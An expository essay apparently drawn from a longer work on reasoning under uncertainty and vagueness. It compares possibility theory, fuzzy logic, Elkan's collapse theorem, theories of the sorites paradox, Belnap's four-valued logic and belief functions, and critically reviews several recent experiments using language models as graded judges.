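|---|---|---|
| She lives alone | 1 | 0.3 |
| She does not live alone | 0.7 | 0 |
| She has no lodger | 1 | 0.7 |
| She lives alone or she does not | 1 | 1 |
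| She lives alone and she does not | 0 | 0 |

The possibility of "A or B" is always the larger of the two possibilities, and the necessity of "A and B" is always the smaller of the two necessities. But the possibility of "A and B" and the necessity of "A or B" can't be computed from the values of A and B alone. If "she lives alone" has possibility 1 and "she does not live alone" has possibility 0.7, taking the minimum would give 0.7 for both together, but the right value is 0 because they can't both be true. With probability, only "not A" can be computed from the value of its part, as 1 minus the probability of A.

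Critics have often missed this restriction. The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, a strong advocate of probability, wrote that possibility theory takes the possibility of "A and B" to be the minimum of their separate possibilities. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, call this wrong, since the minimum is only an upper limit unless A and B concern matters that don't interact. If the theory used both this rule and the maximum for "or" everywhere, nothing could be uncertain. Either A or its negation must be true, so the maximum rule requires one of them to have a possibility of 1, and since they can't both be true, the minimum rule would require the other to have a possibility of 0.

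Possibility theory gives the sensible answers for the crash. Without any information, "alive" and "dead" both have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. "Alive and dead" has a possibility of 0, and "alive or dead" has a necessity of 1. If the theory uses only 0 and 1, a statement is possible if some remaining completion makes it true, and necessary if they all do. According to *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, this all-or-nothing version is already embedded in ordinary propositional logic.

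The graded version suits a machine that has to build on its own conclusions. Suppose an assistant accepts a statement whenever its confidence in it reaches some threshold. It would be awkward if it accepted "she lives alone" and "she is over 65" but not the two together. Dubois and Prade show that a measure of confidence avoids this at every threshold only if the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, which makes it a necessity measure. Probability does not avoid it. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would accept each of ten independent statements with probability 0.9 but reject their conjunction, which has a probability of only about 0.35.

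That last figure is also an argument against possibility theory. If the office copies ten facts into each file from unrelated records, and each record is wrong one time in ten, about 65% of files will contain at least one wrong fact. Possibility theory doesn't account for this accumulation of small errors, because a necessity of 0.9 for each fact gives a necessity of 0.9 for all ten together. The theory works best when the office can rank the possibilities but has no frequencies for them.

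### Elkan's theorem

The arguments so far concern degrees of belief. In his 1994 article, Elkan aimed at fuzzy logic itself, with a theorem about degrees of truth. He assumed the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and subtraction from 1 for "not". He also assumed that logically equivalent statements have the same degree, and counted these two as equivalent:

- not (A and not B)
- B or (not A and not B)

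Fuzzy logic usually gives "A and B" the smaller of the two statements' degrees of truth, "A or B" the larger, and "not A" 1 minus the degree of A. Elkan also assumed that "not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)" have the same degree, since both are ways of writing "if A then B" in classical logic. He proved that under these assumptions, the degrees of any two statements are either equal or add up to 1. If one statement is wholly true, every other statement must therefore be wholly true or wholly false, and fuzzy logic reduces to classical logic.

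To see how the equivalence causes the collapse, let A be "the heating is broken", with degree 0, and let B be "the house is in poor repair", with degree 0.5. The first formula gives 1 − min(0, 0.5) = 1. The second gives max(0.5, min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5. Dubois, Prade and Smets used the same two degrees in their counterexample to the equivalence.

If a and b are the degrees of A and B, the first formula gives a higher result whenever a is below both b and 1 − b. For the equivalence to hold, a must therefore be at least as large as the smaller of b and 1 − b. The same must hold with "not A" in place of A, so the smaller of a and 1 − a can't be below the smaller of b and 1 − b. Swapping A and B gives the reverse inequality. The two minimums are therefore equal, so b is either a or 1 − a.

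### The dispute over the theorem

The dispute was mainly about whether anyone in fuzzy logic had ever accepted Elkan's equivalence. There was little disagreement about the mathematics. George Klir and Bo Yuan objected that the proof relied on eight equivalences while the theorem stated only one, but Elkan had meant A and B to stand for any statements, including negated ones.

Dubois, Prade and Smets said that no author in a literature of more than 10,000 papers had seriously considered Elkan's requirement that classically equivalent formulas have the same truth value. Fuzzy logic keeps many classical laws, such as the one that "A and A" equals A, but not the law of excluded middle. Elkan's second formula expands into "(not A or B) and (B or not B)", so it is equivalent to his first only if that law holds. If a man of 1.75 m is tall to degree 0.5, then "he is tall or not tall" also has degree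 0.5. Dubois, Prade and Smets considered this natural for a property that comes in degrees.

Elkan had already conceded in his article that fuzzy logic avoids the collapse if it accepts only the equivalences that its own operators generate, but he thought that these allowed only restricted reasoning. He also warned that dropping the law of excluded middle isn't enough to avoid the collapse. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians use because it demands constructive proofs, also drops this law, but combining its equivalences with the fuzzy operators still leaves only two truth values.

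His critics answered that restricted reasoning can be useful. Dubois, Prade and Smets cited R. C. T. Lee's 1972 result about resolution, a standard method of automated proof. If all the premises of a resolution step have degrees above 0.5, the conclusion's degree lies between the lowest and highest premise degrees. A fuzzy program can therefore chain some inferences without contradicting itself.

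But Elkan had identified a practical danger. He chose a complicated equivalence because a programmer might apply it without noticing, for example when simplifying rules to make them run faster. In the heating example, two programmers could write the same requirement in two classically equivalent forms, and the house would score 1 in one program and 0.5 in the other. B. Chandrasekaran, the computer scientist who had cited the Mycin experiment, thought giving up classical equivalence was formally reasonable but expected the resulting system to be hard to work with.

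The theorem therefore shows that the usual tools for rewriting logical formulas are unsafe for fuzzy rules, not that fuzzy logic is inconsistent. It also shows that the unsafe steps don't always look like the law of excluded middle.

### Is partial truth a kind of uncertainty?

Dubois, Prade and Smets accused Elkan of overlooking the difference between partial truth and uncertainty. Elkan replied that AI researchers had not forgotten the distinction, but he doubted that it was uniquely important and wondered whether it was well defined. "Around 1.80 m" and "tall" are both imprecise, but perhaps in different ways, and probability might represent some kinds of imprecision.

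Dubois and Prade, two of Cheeseman's opponents, partly agree with him on that last point, since they accept his definition of vagueness as uncertainty about meaning. Suppose that a quarter of people use "young" for ages up to 25, half for ages up to 30, and a quarter for ages up to 35. A woman of 28 is then young to degree 0.75, because three quarters of people use a meaning that includes her. Reading the degree as a probability brings back the crash problem. She is "young and not young" under none of these meanings, so the probability is 0, but the minimum rule gives 0.25.

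The same membership function can represent partial truth or uncertainty, depending on how it is used. *Possibilistic logic*, by Dubois, Lang and Prade, illustrates this with the sentence "John is tall". If John's height is known to be 1.78 m, the membership function for "tall" gives the sentence a degree of truth. If the sentence is the only information about John, the same function ranks his possible heights by how plausible they are.

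A degree of truth can even reveal the fact it depends on. Under the office's membership function for "in poor repair", only a house with 24 defects has a degree of 0.7. Someone who doesn't know how many defects a house has can't know its degree either, so 0.7 would be a strange way to express ignorance. Elkan may be right that there are more than two kinds of imprecision, but a programmer can still ask whether more information about the house would change the number.

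This matters most when a statement is both vague and uncertain. Suppose again that a house is unvisited, and that half the buildings on its street have 10 defects and half have 30. "In poor repair" has degree 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, with an average of 0.5. An assistant that puts this average into a fuzzy table gets 0.5 for "in poor repair and not in poor repair". If it applies the table to each case and then averages the results, it gets 0, which is correct because the statement is wholly false of both kinds of house. For an inspected house with exactly 20 defects, "in poor repair" also has degree 0.5, but the fuzzy table gives 0.5 in either order.

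## Vague questions, the strongest case for degrees of truth

An inspector who has counted exactly 20 defects in a house may still be unable to say whether it is "in poor repair", even though no facts are missing. Machines face the same difficulty when asked whether a man of 1.75 m is tall, a comment is rude or a summary is faithful to its source. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* that probability can't help here because it measures uncertainty about facts and presupposes well-defined statements, whereas fuzzy logic deals with the imprecision of the concepts themselves.

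Some hard cases can be settled by further inquiry. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, but she can settle the matter by calculating his body mass index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the term "absolute borderline case" only for a case that no method of inquiry could settle. Ambiguity is different from vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A moderator can choose one of these meanings, but "emotionally harmful" will still have borderline cases.

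### The sorites paradox

The sorites paradox, illustrated in section one by a person who ages by nanoseconds, is named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it is usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the 4th century BC. The argument is that one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

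To see how degrees of truth answer the paradox, suppose that "tall" has degree 0 up to 1.65 m and degree 1 from 1.85 m, and rises in a straight line in between. A man of 1.75 m is then tall to degree 0.5. Now line up 201 men, from 1.85 m down to 1.65 m, each a millimetre shorter than the last:

- A man of 1.850 m is tall.
- If a man of 1.850 m is tall, then a man of 1.849 m is tall.
- If a man of 1.849 m is tall, then a man of 1.848 m is tall.
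- After 198 more steps of this kind, a man of 1.650 m is tall.

The conclusion is false, so in classical logic at least one of the steps must be false too. A single millimetre then separates the tall men from the rest.

With degrees of truth, no step has to be false. Each millimetre lowers the degree of "he is tall" by 0.005, and Łukasiewicz's "if" subtracts that loss from 1, so each step is true to degree 0.995. The losses add up, so after 100 steps the argument guarantees a degree of only 0.5, and after 200 steps it guarantees nothing. People accept each step because it is nearly true, but go wrong by treating all 200 steps as fully true.

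This explanation depends on the choice of "if". The table compares the three main systems at several points in the line.

| Step down from | Degree of "he is tall" | Łukasiewicz "if" | Product "if" | Minimum "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.850 m | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 1.800 m | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.745 |
| 1.750 m | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| 1.660 m | 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
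| 1.651 m | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |

Only Łukasiewicz's version explains why every step looks equally convincing. In the system based on the minimum, the step at 1.75 m is less than half true, though nobody finds it harder to accept than the first.

Logicians also disagree about whether the argument is valid. It is valid if wholly true premises only have to lead to a wholly true conclusion, though not all of its premises are wholly true. Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that a conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise. By that standard, the argument fails at the second step, which starts from two premises of degree 0.995 and reaches a conclusion of degree 0.99.

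### Fine's patch of colour

Zadeh adopted Łukasiewicz's rules, including the one that gives "A and B" the lower of the two values, and read the values as degrees of truth. Copeland and Proudfoot (2004) point out that in 1922 Łukasiewicz had read them as degrees of probability, and ask whether there is any reason to expect the same rules to suit both readings.

The best-known argument that degrees of truth don't suit vagueness comes from the philosopher Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because the two words exclude each other. But "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is as indefinite as "the blob is pink". He calls such logical links between borderline statements penumbral connections.

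The argument has the same form as the one about John Doe, the missing passenger. But here a fuzzy logician can't reply that the case is about degrees of belief, because "pink" is vague and everyone can see the colour.

Fine adds that the blob may also be a borderline case of "small". If it is pink, red and small to degree 0.5 each, the usual versions of "and" give these results:

| Statement | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Fine's verdict |
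|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink and red | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | false |
| pink and pink | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | indefinite |
| pink and small | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | indefinite |

A defender of fuzzy logic could use Łukasiewicz's "and" for pairs of words that exclude each other and the minimum for all other pairs. This gets all three cases right, but someone has to know what the words mean before choosing between the two rules.

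The minimum has some support when the words are unconnected. Suppose Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, and we have confidence of 0.5 in each. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that he is old and bald as that he is old. Multiplication would give 0.25, or about 0.001 for ten unconnected borderline properties, which seems too low for a man who is a middling case of each. But the minimum fails again if we add a precise fact that nobody has checked. We should be less confident that Donald is old and bald and has an even number of hairs than that he is old and bald.

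Fine's own solution applies supervaluation to the meanings of words. A statement is true if it holds under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Wherever we draw the line between pink and red, the blob falls on only one side, so the statement that it is pink and red is false.

This creates a problem in the sorites. Every way of making "tall" precise puts a cutoff somewhere in the line of men, so it is true that one of them is tall while the next man isn't, although this isn't true of any particular man. Supervaluationists reply that there would be a real sharp boundary only if it were true of a particular man. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and Fine (2015) moved to a different theory in *The possibility of vagueness*.

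### Exact degrees for inexact words

If the office says a man of 1.75 m is tall to degree 0.5, he may ask why the degree isn't 0.48. Fuzzy logic replaces one sharp line, between true and false, with infinitely many, such as the line between statements true to degree 0.323483925 and those that are truer. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply. A straight line is a bad model of a circle and a triangle is not much better, but a polygon with enough sides is a very good one.

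The polygon reply works if the numbers are only a model. But it gives the office no way to choose the numbers, and it doesn't solve the problem of higher-order vagueness, that borderline cases have unclear limits too. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. In the line of men, "tall" stops being wholly true at exactly 1.850 m, and that limit is no easier to justify than a cutoff at 1.750 m.

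A single scale also requires that any two cases can be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness or saturation, so that neither is clearly redder. Similarly, an inspector may be unable to say whether a house with a leaking roof is in worse repair than one with damp walls.

Nicholas Smith, who defended degrees of truth in a 2008 book, separates two complaints about boundaries. One is that nothing seems to fix where a boundary lies, and the other is that there is a sudden jump from true to false between two almost identical cases. Smith thinks a word is vague because it has no such jumps. As Williams (2011) summarizes the idea in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, "bald" is vague because if two people have very similar hair, the statements that each is bald are very similar in respect of truth. "True" and "false" are not similar,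 so a theory with only those two values has to put a jump somewhere, while a theory with degrees doesn't.

That answers the complaint about jumps. Smith answers the complaint about location by allowing a word several acceptable interpretations. Under one of them, "tall" might rise from 1.65 m to 1.85 m, and under another from 1.68 m to 1.83 m. A man of 1.75 m is then tall to degree 0.5 under the first and about 0.47 under the second, and neither is the only correct value. The housing office could likewise check whether a decision stays the same under several reasonable membership functions.

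### Vagueness as ignorance

Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the epistemic theory, accepts the sharp boundary. He holds that one man in the line is the shortest tall man, and that vagueness is our ignorance of which man it is. In his view, the boundary depends on how all speakers use the word "tall", in a way too complicated for anyone to work out.

Williamson also explains why measuring and thinking harder wouldn't reveal the boundary. Suppose someone says a man of 1.750 m is tall, and the boundary happens to lie just below him. The statement is true, but the speaker would have said the same if the boundary had been a millimetre higher, so the speaker was right by luck and didn't know that the man was tall. Knowledge needs a margin for error, which means one can know that a man is tall only if slightly shorter men are tall too, so nobody can know where the boundary is.

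If Williamson is right, probability suits vague questions after all. If the boundary is equally likely to lie at any of the 200 steps, the probability that a man of 1.75 m is tall is 0.5. Each step holds with a probability of 0.995, because it fails only if the boundary lies there. Łukasiewicz's logic gives the same two numbers. The two theories differ over the general rule that anyone a millimetre shorter than a tall man is tall. Fuzzy logic usually makes a general statement as true as its least true instance, so the rule is true to degree 0.995. For Williamson the rule is certainly false, because the boundary lies at one of the steps.

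Even supporters of the epistemic theory admit it is hard to believe. Smith says we can't even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair. Hartry Field doubts that a rational man could fear he has just passed the threshold of old age. If there were a hidden boundary, guesses and fears about it ought to make sense, as they do for a hidden illness.

A supporter of probability can reply with a series of bets. Someone who bets, for each day of his life, that he won't become old that day must lose one of the bets, since he does become old. He should therefore give each day a small probability. But this argument assumes that he becomes old on a single day, which believers in degrees of truth deny.

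### Degrees that obey the laws of probability

Dorothy Edgington's 1996 theory keeps degrees but drops truth tables. She calls the degrees "verities" and defines them as closeness to clear truth. They follow the laws of probability, although they don't measure uncertainty about a hidden fact.

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains the theory with two borderline tall men, Tim and the slightly shorter Tek. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A times the conditional verity of B given A, which is the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. If we count Tek as tall, we must count Tim as tall too, so the conditional verity of "Tim is tall" given "Tek is tall" is 1. If "Tek is tall" has verity 0.4 and "Tim is tall" has 0.45, then "Both are tall" has verity 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. "Tek is tall and Tim isn't" has verity 0.4 × 0 = 0, which is right,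 since Tim is taller. The minimum rule would give it min(0.4, 0.55) = 0.4.

Edgington's answer to the sorites resembles the fuzzy one. In a valid argument, the conclusion can fall short of 1 by at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls. With 200 steps that each fall short by 0.005, the conclusion can drop to 0.

Keefe objects that this works only for the long version of the argument. The short version uses the general rule about a difference of one millimetre, and Edgington's theory gives that rule verity 0, so being nearly true can't be what makes it plausible. Edgington considers the long version more basic. Keefe answers that people believe each of the 200 steps because they already think a millimetre is too little to matter, and that nobody comes to believe the general rule by surveying the steps.

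The table compares the four theories. The fuzzy column uses the minimum for "and" and Łukasiewicz's "if". In Edgington's column, "if A then B" means "not both A and not B".

| Statement | Fuzzy logic | Fine (1975) | Williamson | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man of 1.750 m is tall | 0.5 | neither true nor false | true or false, but nobody can know which | 0.5 |
| If he is tall, so is a man of 1.749 m | 0.995 | neither true nor false | true or false, but nobody can know which | 0.995 |
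| Anyone 1 mm shorter than a tall man is tall | 0.995 | false | false | 0 |
| The blob is pink and red | 0.5 | false | false | 0 |

Fuzzy logic alone explains why the general rule is so tempting, and it alone gets the blob wrong.

It is also unclear what verities measure. Decock and Douven (2017) derive them from relations between concepts in a conceptual space, and argue that this explains why they would behave like probabilities. Edgington suggests that her theory and classical logic describe the same phenomenon without competing. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this, arguing that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how verities relate to truth-values.

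### Smith on partial truth and partial belief

Smith uses degrees of truth to explain degrees of belief. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, quotes his formula that "degree of belief is expected truth-value". To apply it, one multiplies the statement's degree of truth in each possible situation by the probability of that situation and adds the results.

Suppose a witness saw a man whose height was either 1.75 m, with probability 0.6, or 1.85 m, with probability 0.4. "He is tall" has a degree of truth of 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The degree of belief that he is tall is the expected degree of truth, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If "tall" had a precise cutoff, every degree of truth would be 0 or 1, and the formula would give an ordinary probability. If the man's height were known, the formula would give the degree of truth at that height.

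The formula shows how one number can reflect both vagueness and missing facts. But an assistant that stores only the 0.7 can't tell how much comes from each, so it doesn't know whether measuring the man would help.

Smith's formula also has the problem of the blob. Once we know that a man is 1.75 m tall, the minimum rule gives "he is tall and he isn't" a degree of 0.5, so by Smith's formula we should half-believe it. Similarly, we should believe "Tek is tall and Tim isn't" to degree 0.4. Someone who thinks these statements deserve no belief at all has to reject either the formula or the minimum rule.

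### What annotators' disagreements measure

Elkan reads a degree of truth as the probability that people would apply the word, so anyone can check the number. This reading handles penumbral connections, because "pink and red" gets 0 if nobody calls the blob both. It also weakens the claim by Le Mouël and colleagues that probability has nothing to offer here, because "this person will call him tall" is a well-defined event even though "he is tall" is vague.

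The probability has to depend on context. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) models vague expressions of time relative to different types of event. "Recently" might cover several months for a wedding but only a few hours for a meal, so a survey about the word in general would reveal little about either.

Human annotators, who label data for training and testing machines, provide a test of Elkan's idea. In *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge*, Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected 2,302 messages that medical students had typed to a language model playing a patient. Seven judges independently rated every message on four scales. The professionalism scale had three levels: "unprofessional", "borderline" and "appropriate".

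If four judges choose "appropriate" and three choose "borderline", the message is appropriate to degree 4/7, or about 0.57, on Elkan's reading. But if all seven choose "borderline", its degree is 0, the same as for an open insult, because nobody has called it appropriate. Agreement among judges therefore doesn't prove that a case is clear. Elkan's reading works better if the judges must answer yes or no, because a middling message would then probably split them.

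Disagreement among annotators doesn't prove that a question is vague. They may misread a message, understand a word in different senses, or apply different but precise standards. A split vote on "harmful" might mean that some annotators were thinking of physical harm and others of hurt feelings. Asking annotators for their reasons, or asking the same annotator again later, would help separate these causes.

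Zheng and colleagues kept only the most frequent label for each message instead of training on the split, so a 4–3 vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Storing each label's share of the votes would have preserved the evidence that a message was borderline.

### Language models as fuzzy judges

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on these labels and also included worked examples in the prompt. They tried several models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and used 1,611 messages for training, 231 for validation and 461 for testing.

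| Criterion | Number of levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 3 | 84.0% |
| Medical relevance | 3 | 82.0% |
| Ethical behaviour | 5 | 82.4% |
| Contextual distraction | 4 | 83.3% |

Zheng and colleagues say that the system beat two baselines, prompting alone and always choosing the most common label, but they give no scores for either. The missing scores matter because most students presumably behave well. If 80% of the messages were "appropriate", a program that always answered "appropriate" would be right 80% of the time.

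The system is fuzzy mainly in name, because it picks one level for each criterion and never combines degrees with "and", "or" or "if". Its training loss, cross-entropy, treats the levels as unordered categories, so it doesn't penalize choosing "dangerous" for a "safe" message more than choosing "mostly safe". The decimals in its output are degrees of belief rather than degrees of truth. For the message "Chest xray", it chose "not distracting", and the 0.99 it gave is its confidence in that label. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites this work in support of the idea that reasoning models might be "fuzzy reasoners", but the experiment shows only that a model can learn to predict labels with more than two levels.

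*Fuzzy Reasoning Chain (FRC)* (2025), from a team based mainly at the telecoms company China Unicom, comes closer to using degrees of truth. It asks a language model to judge whether a text is positive or negative:

1. The model picks out emotional keywords and gives each a degree of membership in "positive" and another in "negative". The two needn't add up to 1.
2. Each part of the text takes the highest degree among its keywords.
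3. The model weights the parts according to tone, irony and context, and adds them up.
4. The class with the higher total wins, and a tie counts as neutral.

For example, the method scores a review that calls a film wonderful but its ending terrible at 0.905 for both classes. A second review, which calls the plot a bit plain but the film acceptable, gets 0.425 for both. The main baseline follows similar steps but uses probabilities that add up to 1. It gives both reviews 0.5 for each class, so its scores don't distinguish strong mixed feelings from mild ones.

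The team tested the method on 1,791 English tweets and on Chinese reviews of takeaway food. The table gives F1 scores and includes a second baseline, direct prompting, which simply asks for the answer.

| Data and model | Direct prompting | Steps with probabilities | Steps with membership degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Tweets, DeepSeek 32B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
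| Tweets, DeepSeek 14B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Reviews, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reviews, DeepSeek 32B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Reviews, DeepSeek 14B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Membership degrees improved on probabilities by 0.03 to 0.07. The gain was larger on ambiguous texts than on clear ones in five of the six comparisons. However, the team defined a text as ambiguous if the method's two scores differed by no more than 0.3, so which texts counted as ambiguous depended on the method being tested.

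A second experiment resembles a sorites test, because it checks whether small changes in a text cause only small changes in its score. GPT-4o rewrote the texts without changing their sentiment. On a scale where 1 means the scores didn't move at all, membership degrees averaged 0.85 to 0.89 and probabilities 0.77 to 0.82. A judge that gave every text the same score would also get 1, so the team made texts more positive or more negative and checked whether the scores moved in the right direction. Membership degrees did in 89% to 92% of cases, and probabilities in 80% to 85%.

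These results support graded, separate scores for "positive" and "negative", but they aren't evidence for fuzzy logic itself. The method takes a maximum over keywords and then a weighted average, without a fuzzy "and" or "if". Probabilities can also be separate. If the baseline had asked two questions, "does this text express praise?" and "does it express criticism?", the first review could have scored 0.95 on both. The prompts also differ in other ways, so their wording may account for part of the gain.

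Neither experiment tests what Fine and the fuzzy logicians disagree about, which is how the degree of truth of a compound statement depends on the degrees of its parts. To test this, one could write a series of comments, each one word ruder than the last, and ask people and a language model questions about each, including "is it rude?", "is it polite?" and "is it both rude and polite?". If a comment in the middle got about half the votes for "rude" and half for "polite", but almost none for "both", the minimum rule would be a poor model of how people use those words.

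## Telling ignorance, chance and conflict apart

A probability of 0.5 can describe very different situations. A coin that has landed heads in 500,000 of a million tosses has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads on the next one. Someone who knows nothing about an untossed coin may also give heads a probability of 0.5. Vera's passport and pension record disagree about whether she is over 65, so an office that trusts both equally may give the same probability to her being over 65.

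Each situation calls for a different response. We would learn a lot about the new coin from a few hundred tosses, but hardly anything about the old one. We would need to check Vera's documents. Dubois and Prade point out that we are equally uncertain about the next toss of either coin, but our state of knowledge about each coin is different.

They also argue that no fixed probability can represent ignorance. Suppose someone knows nothing about a horse race and therefore gives 0.5 both to "horse 4 will win" and to "an even-numbered horse will win". Since 4 is even, the probability that another even-numbered horse wins is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so this person must be certain that horses 2, 6 and 8 will lose, despite knowing nothing about the race.

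A probabilist would reply that one should list the horses first. With eight horses and no reason to prefer any of them, horse 4 gets probability 1/8 and the even-numbered horses together get 1/2. Dubois and Prade accept this for dice, but object that the builders of an expert system often can't list every possibility in advance.

### Belnap's four values

Belnap imagined a computer that records whether any of its sources has asserted a statement and whether any has denied it, so each statement has one of four possible values.

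| Value | Asserted? | Denied? | Example from Vera's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no | She is a tenant (according to her lease) |
| False | no | yes | She owns her home (the lease rules it out) |
| Both | yes | yes | She is over 65 (her documents disagree) |
| Neither | no | no | She lives alone (she left the box blank) |

"True" here means only that a source has asserted the statement and none has denied it. The lease could still be a forgery.

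"Not" swaps assertions and denials, so it leaves Both and Neither unchanged. The computer counts "A and B" as asserted if it has assertions of both parts, and as denied if it has a denial of either part:

| and | True | False | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | False | Both | Neither |
| **False** | False | False | False | False |
| **Both** | Both | False | Both | False |
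| **Neither** | Neither | False | False | Neither |

For "or", one assertion is enough, but a denial requires denials of both parts:

| or | True | False | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | True | True | True |
| **False** | True | False | Both | Neither |
| **Both** | True | Both | Both | True |
| **Neither** | True | Neither | True | Neither |

Removing the Both rows and columns from these tables leaves the strong Kleene tables, and removing the Neither rows and columns instead leaves the tables of the Logic of Paradox.

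As in the Logic of Paradox, the conflict over Vera's age doesn't spread to unrelated statements. *Multiple-valued Logics* explains that new reports can move a value from Neither to True or False, and from there to Both, but never back. So if the pension office sends a corrected record, the value for Vera's age stays at Both until someone deletes the old record.

The oddest result in Belnap's tables is that a statement marked Both, joined by "and" to one marked Neither, comes out False. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which uses these tables and includes computer-checked proofs, describes such combinations as resolving "pessimistically". "Vera is over 65 and lives alone" comes out False because the pension record contradicts the first half and no source supports the whole. But the passport may be right about her age, and she may live alone, so an office that took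 "False" as a fact about her would refuse her too early.

The tables also lose track of which source made which statement. Suppose that two documents disagree about whether Vera is over 65 and whether she is disabled:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Does either document support "over 65 and disabled"? | Belnap's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | over 65, disabled | not over 65, not disabled | yes, document 1 | Both |
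| Case 2 | over 65, not disabled | not over 65, disabled | no | Both |

The two basic statements have the value Both in each case, so the table must give their combination the same value each time. In case 2, however, the two documents agree that the combination is false.

Didier Dubois objects in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied in *Generalized truth values*. The tables are defensible as a summary of what a computer can work out if it stores only the four values. But an assistant that keeps each document's contents separate can check the whole rule against each document, and gets case 2 right.

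*Reasoning about ignorance and contradiction* rewrites these logics in a language where every statement is true or false and an operator marks what someone knows. Kleene's logic corresponds to the part of this language in which the operator applies only to basic statements and their negations. The full language can also express that the office knows Vera is either married or unmarried, but not which.

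Adding more truth values doesn't change the logic much. A computer that receives reports from several Belnap computers may get any combination of the four values, so it needs 2⁴ = 16 values. A computer that collects reports from several of these 16-valued computers needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Shramko and Wansing report in *Supplement to Truth Values* that the same arguments remain valid at every level.

### Asking a language model to verify and refute

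*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* uses a language model to assign Belnap's values. For each claim, the program asks the model whether it can verify the claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. The claim is labelled Both if the model answers yes twice and Neither if it answers no twice. In the paper's example, the model can neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

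The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual ones. The models returned Both for about 30% of the pairs and Neither for 11% to 20%. The system abstained in all these cases, so it gave a verdict on only 50% to 59% of the pairs. Its average F1 on those pairs was about 0.06 higher than for models that had to call every pair true or false.

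That comparison favours the new method, since any system that skips hard cases should score better on the rest. A fairer baseline would use one question and drop the least confident answers until it covered the same share of pairs as the new method. The two-question method also used about twice as many tokens.

The values depended heavily on the model. In the SimpleQA results, the GPT models returned Both for 59% of claims and almost never returned Neither. The Claude models returned Both for about 20% and Neither for 30%. A model that tends to go along with its prompt may verify a claim when prompted to verify it and refute the same claim when prompted to refute it. A value of Both may then reflect this tendency more than any conflict in the evidence.

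Such conflicts can still be useful warnings. In a medical knowledge base with 228 stated facts and 712 inferred ones, the method found 92 conflicts, including an inference that opioids are not addictive, which the model could refute. The other conclusions remained usable.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Belnap's values cannot represent chance or the strength of evidence. Belief functions, which the statistician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s, give each statement two numbers. The first, belief, is the total weight of the evidence that implies the statement. The second, plausibility, is 1 minus the belief in the statement's negation. The true probability, if there is one, lies between them.

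The method can give weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose the office considers only three options for Vera's household, that she lives alone, with her husband or with a lodger. It gives a weight of 0.5 to "alone" and, based on a neighbour's report, 0.3 to "with her husband or a lodger", and leaves the other 0.2 uncommitted.

| Statement | Belief | Plausibility |
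|---|---|---|
| She lives alone | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| She lives with her husband | 0 | 0.5 |
| She lives with a lodger | 0 | 0.5 |
| She lives with her husband or a lodger | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A single probability distribution would have to split the neighbour's 0.3 between the husband and the lodger, although the neighbour gave no reason for any particular split. If all the weight goes to single possibilities, belief equals plausibility and both are ordinary probabilities. If the pieces of evidence can be ordered so that each implies the next, belief and plausibility are the necessity and possibility measures of possibility theory.

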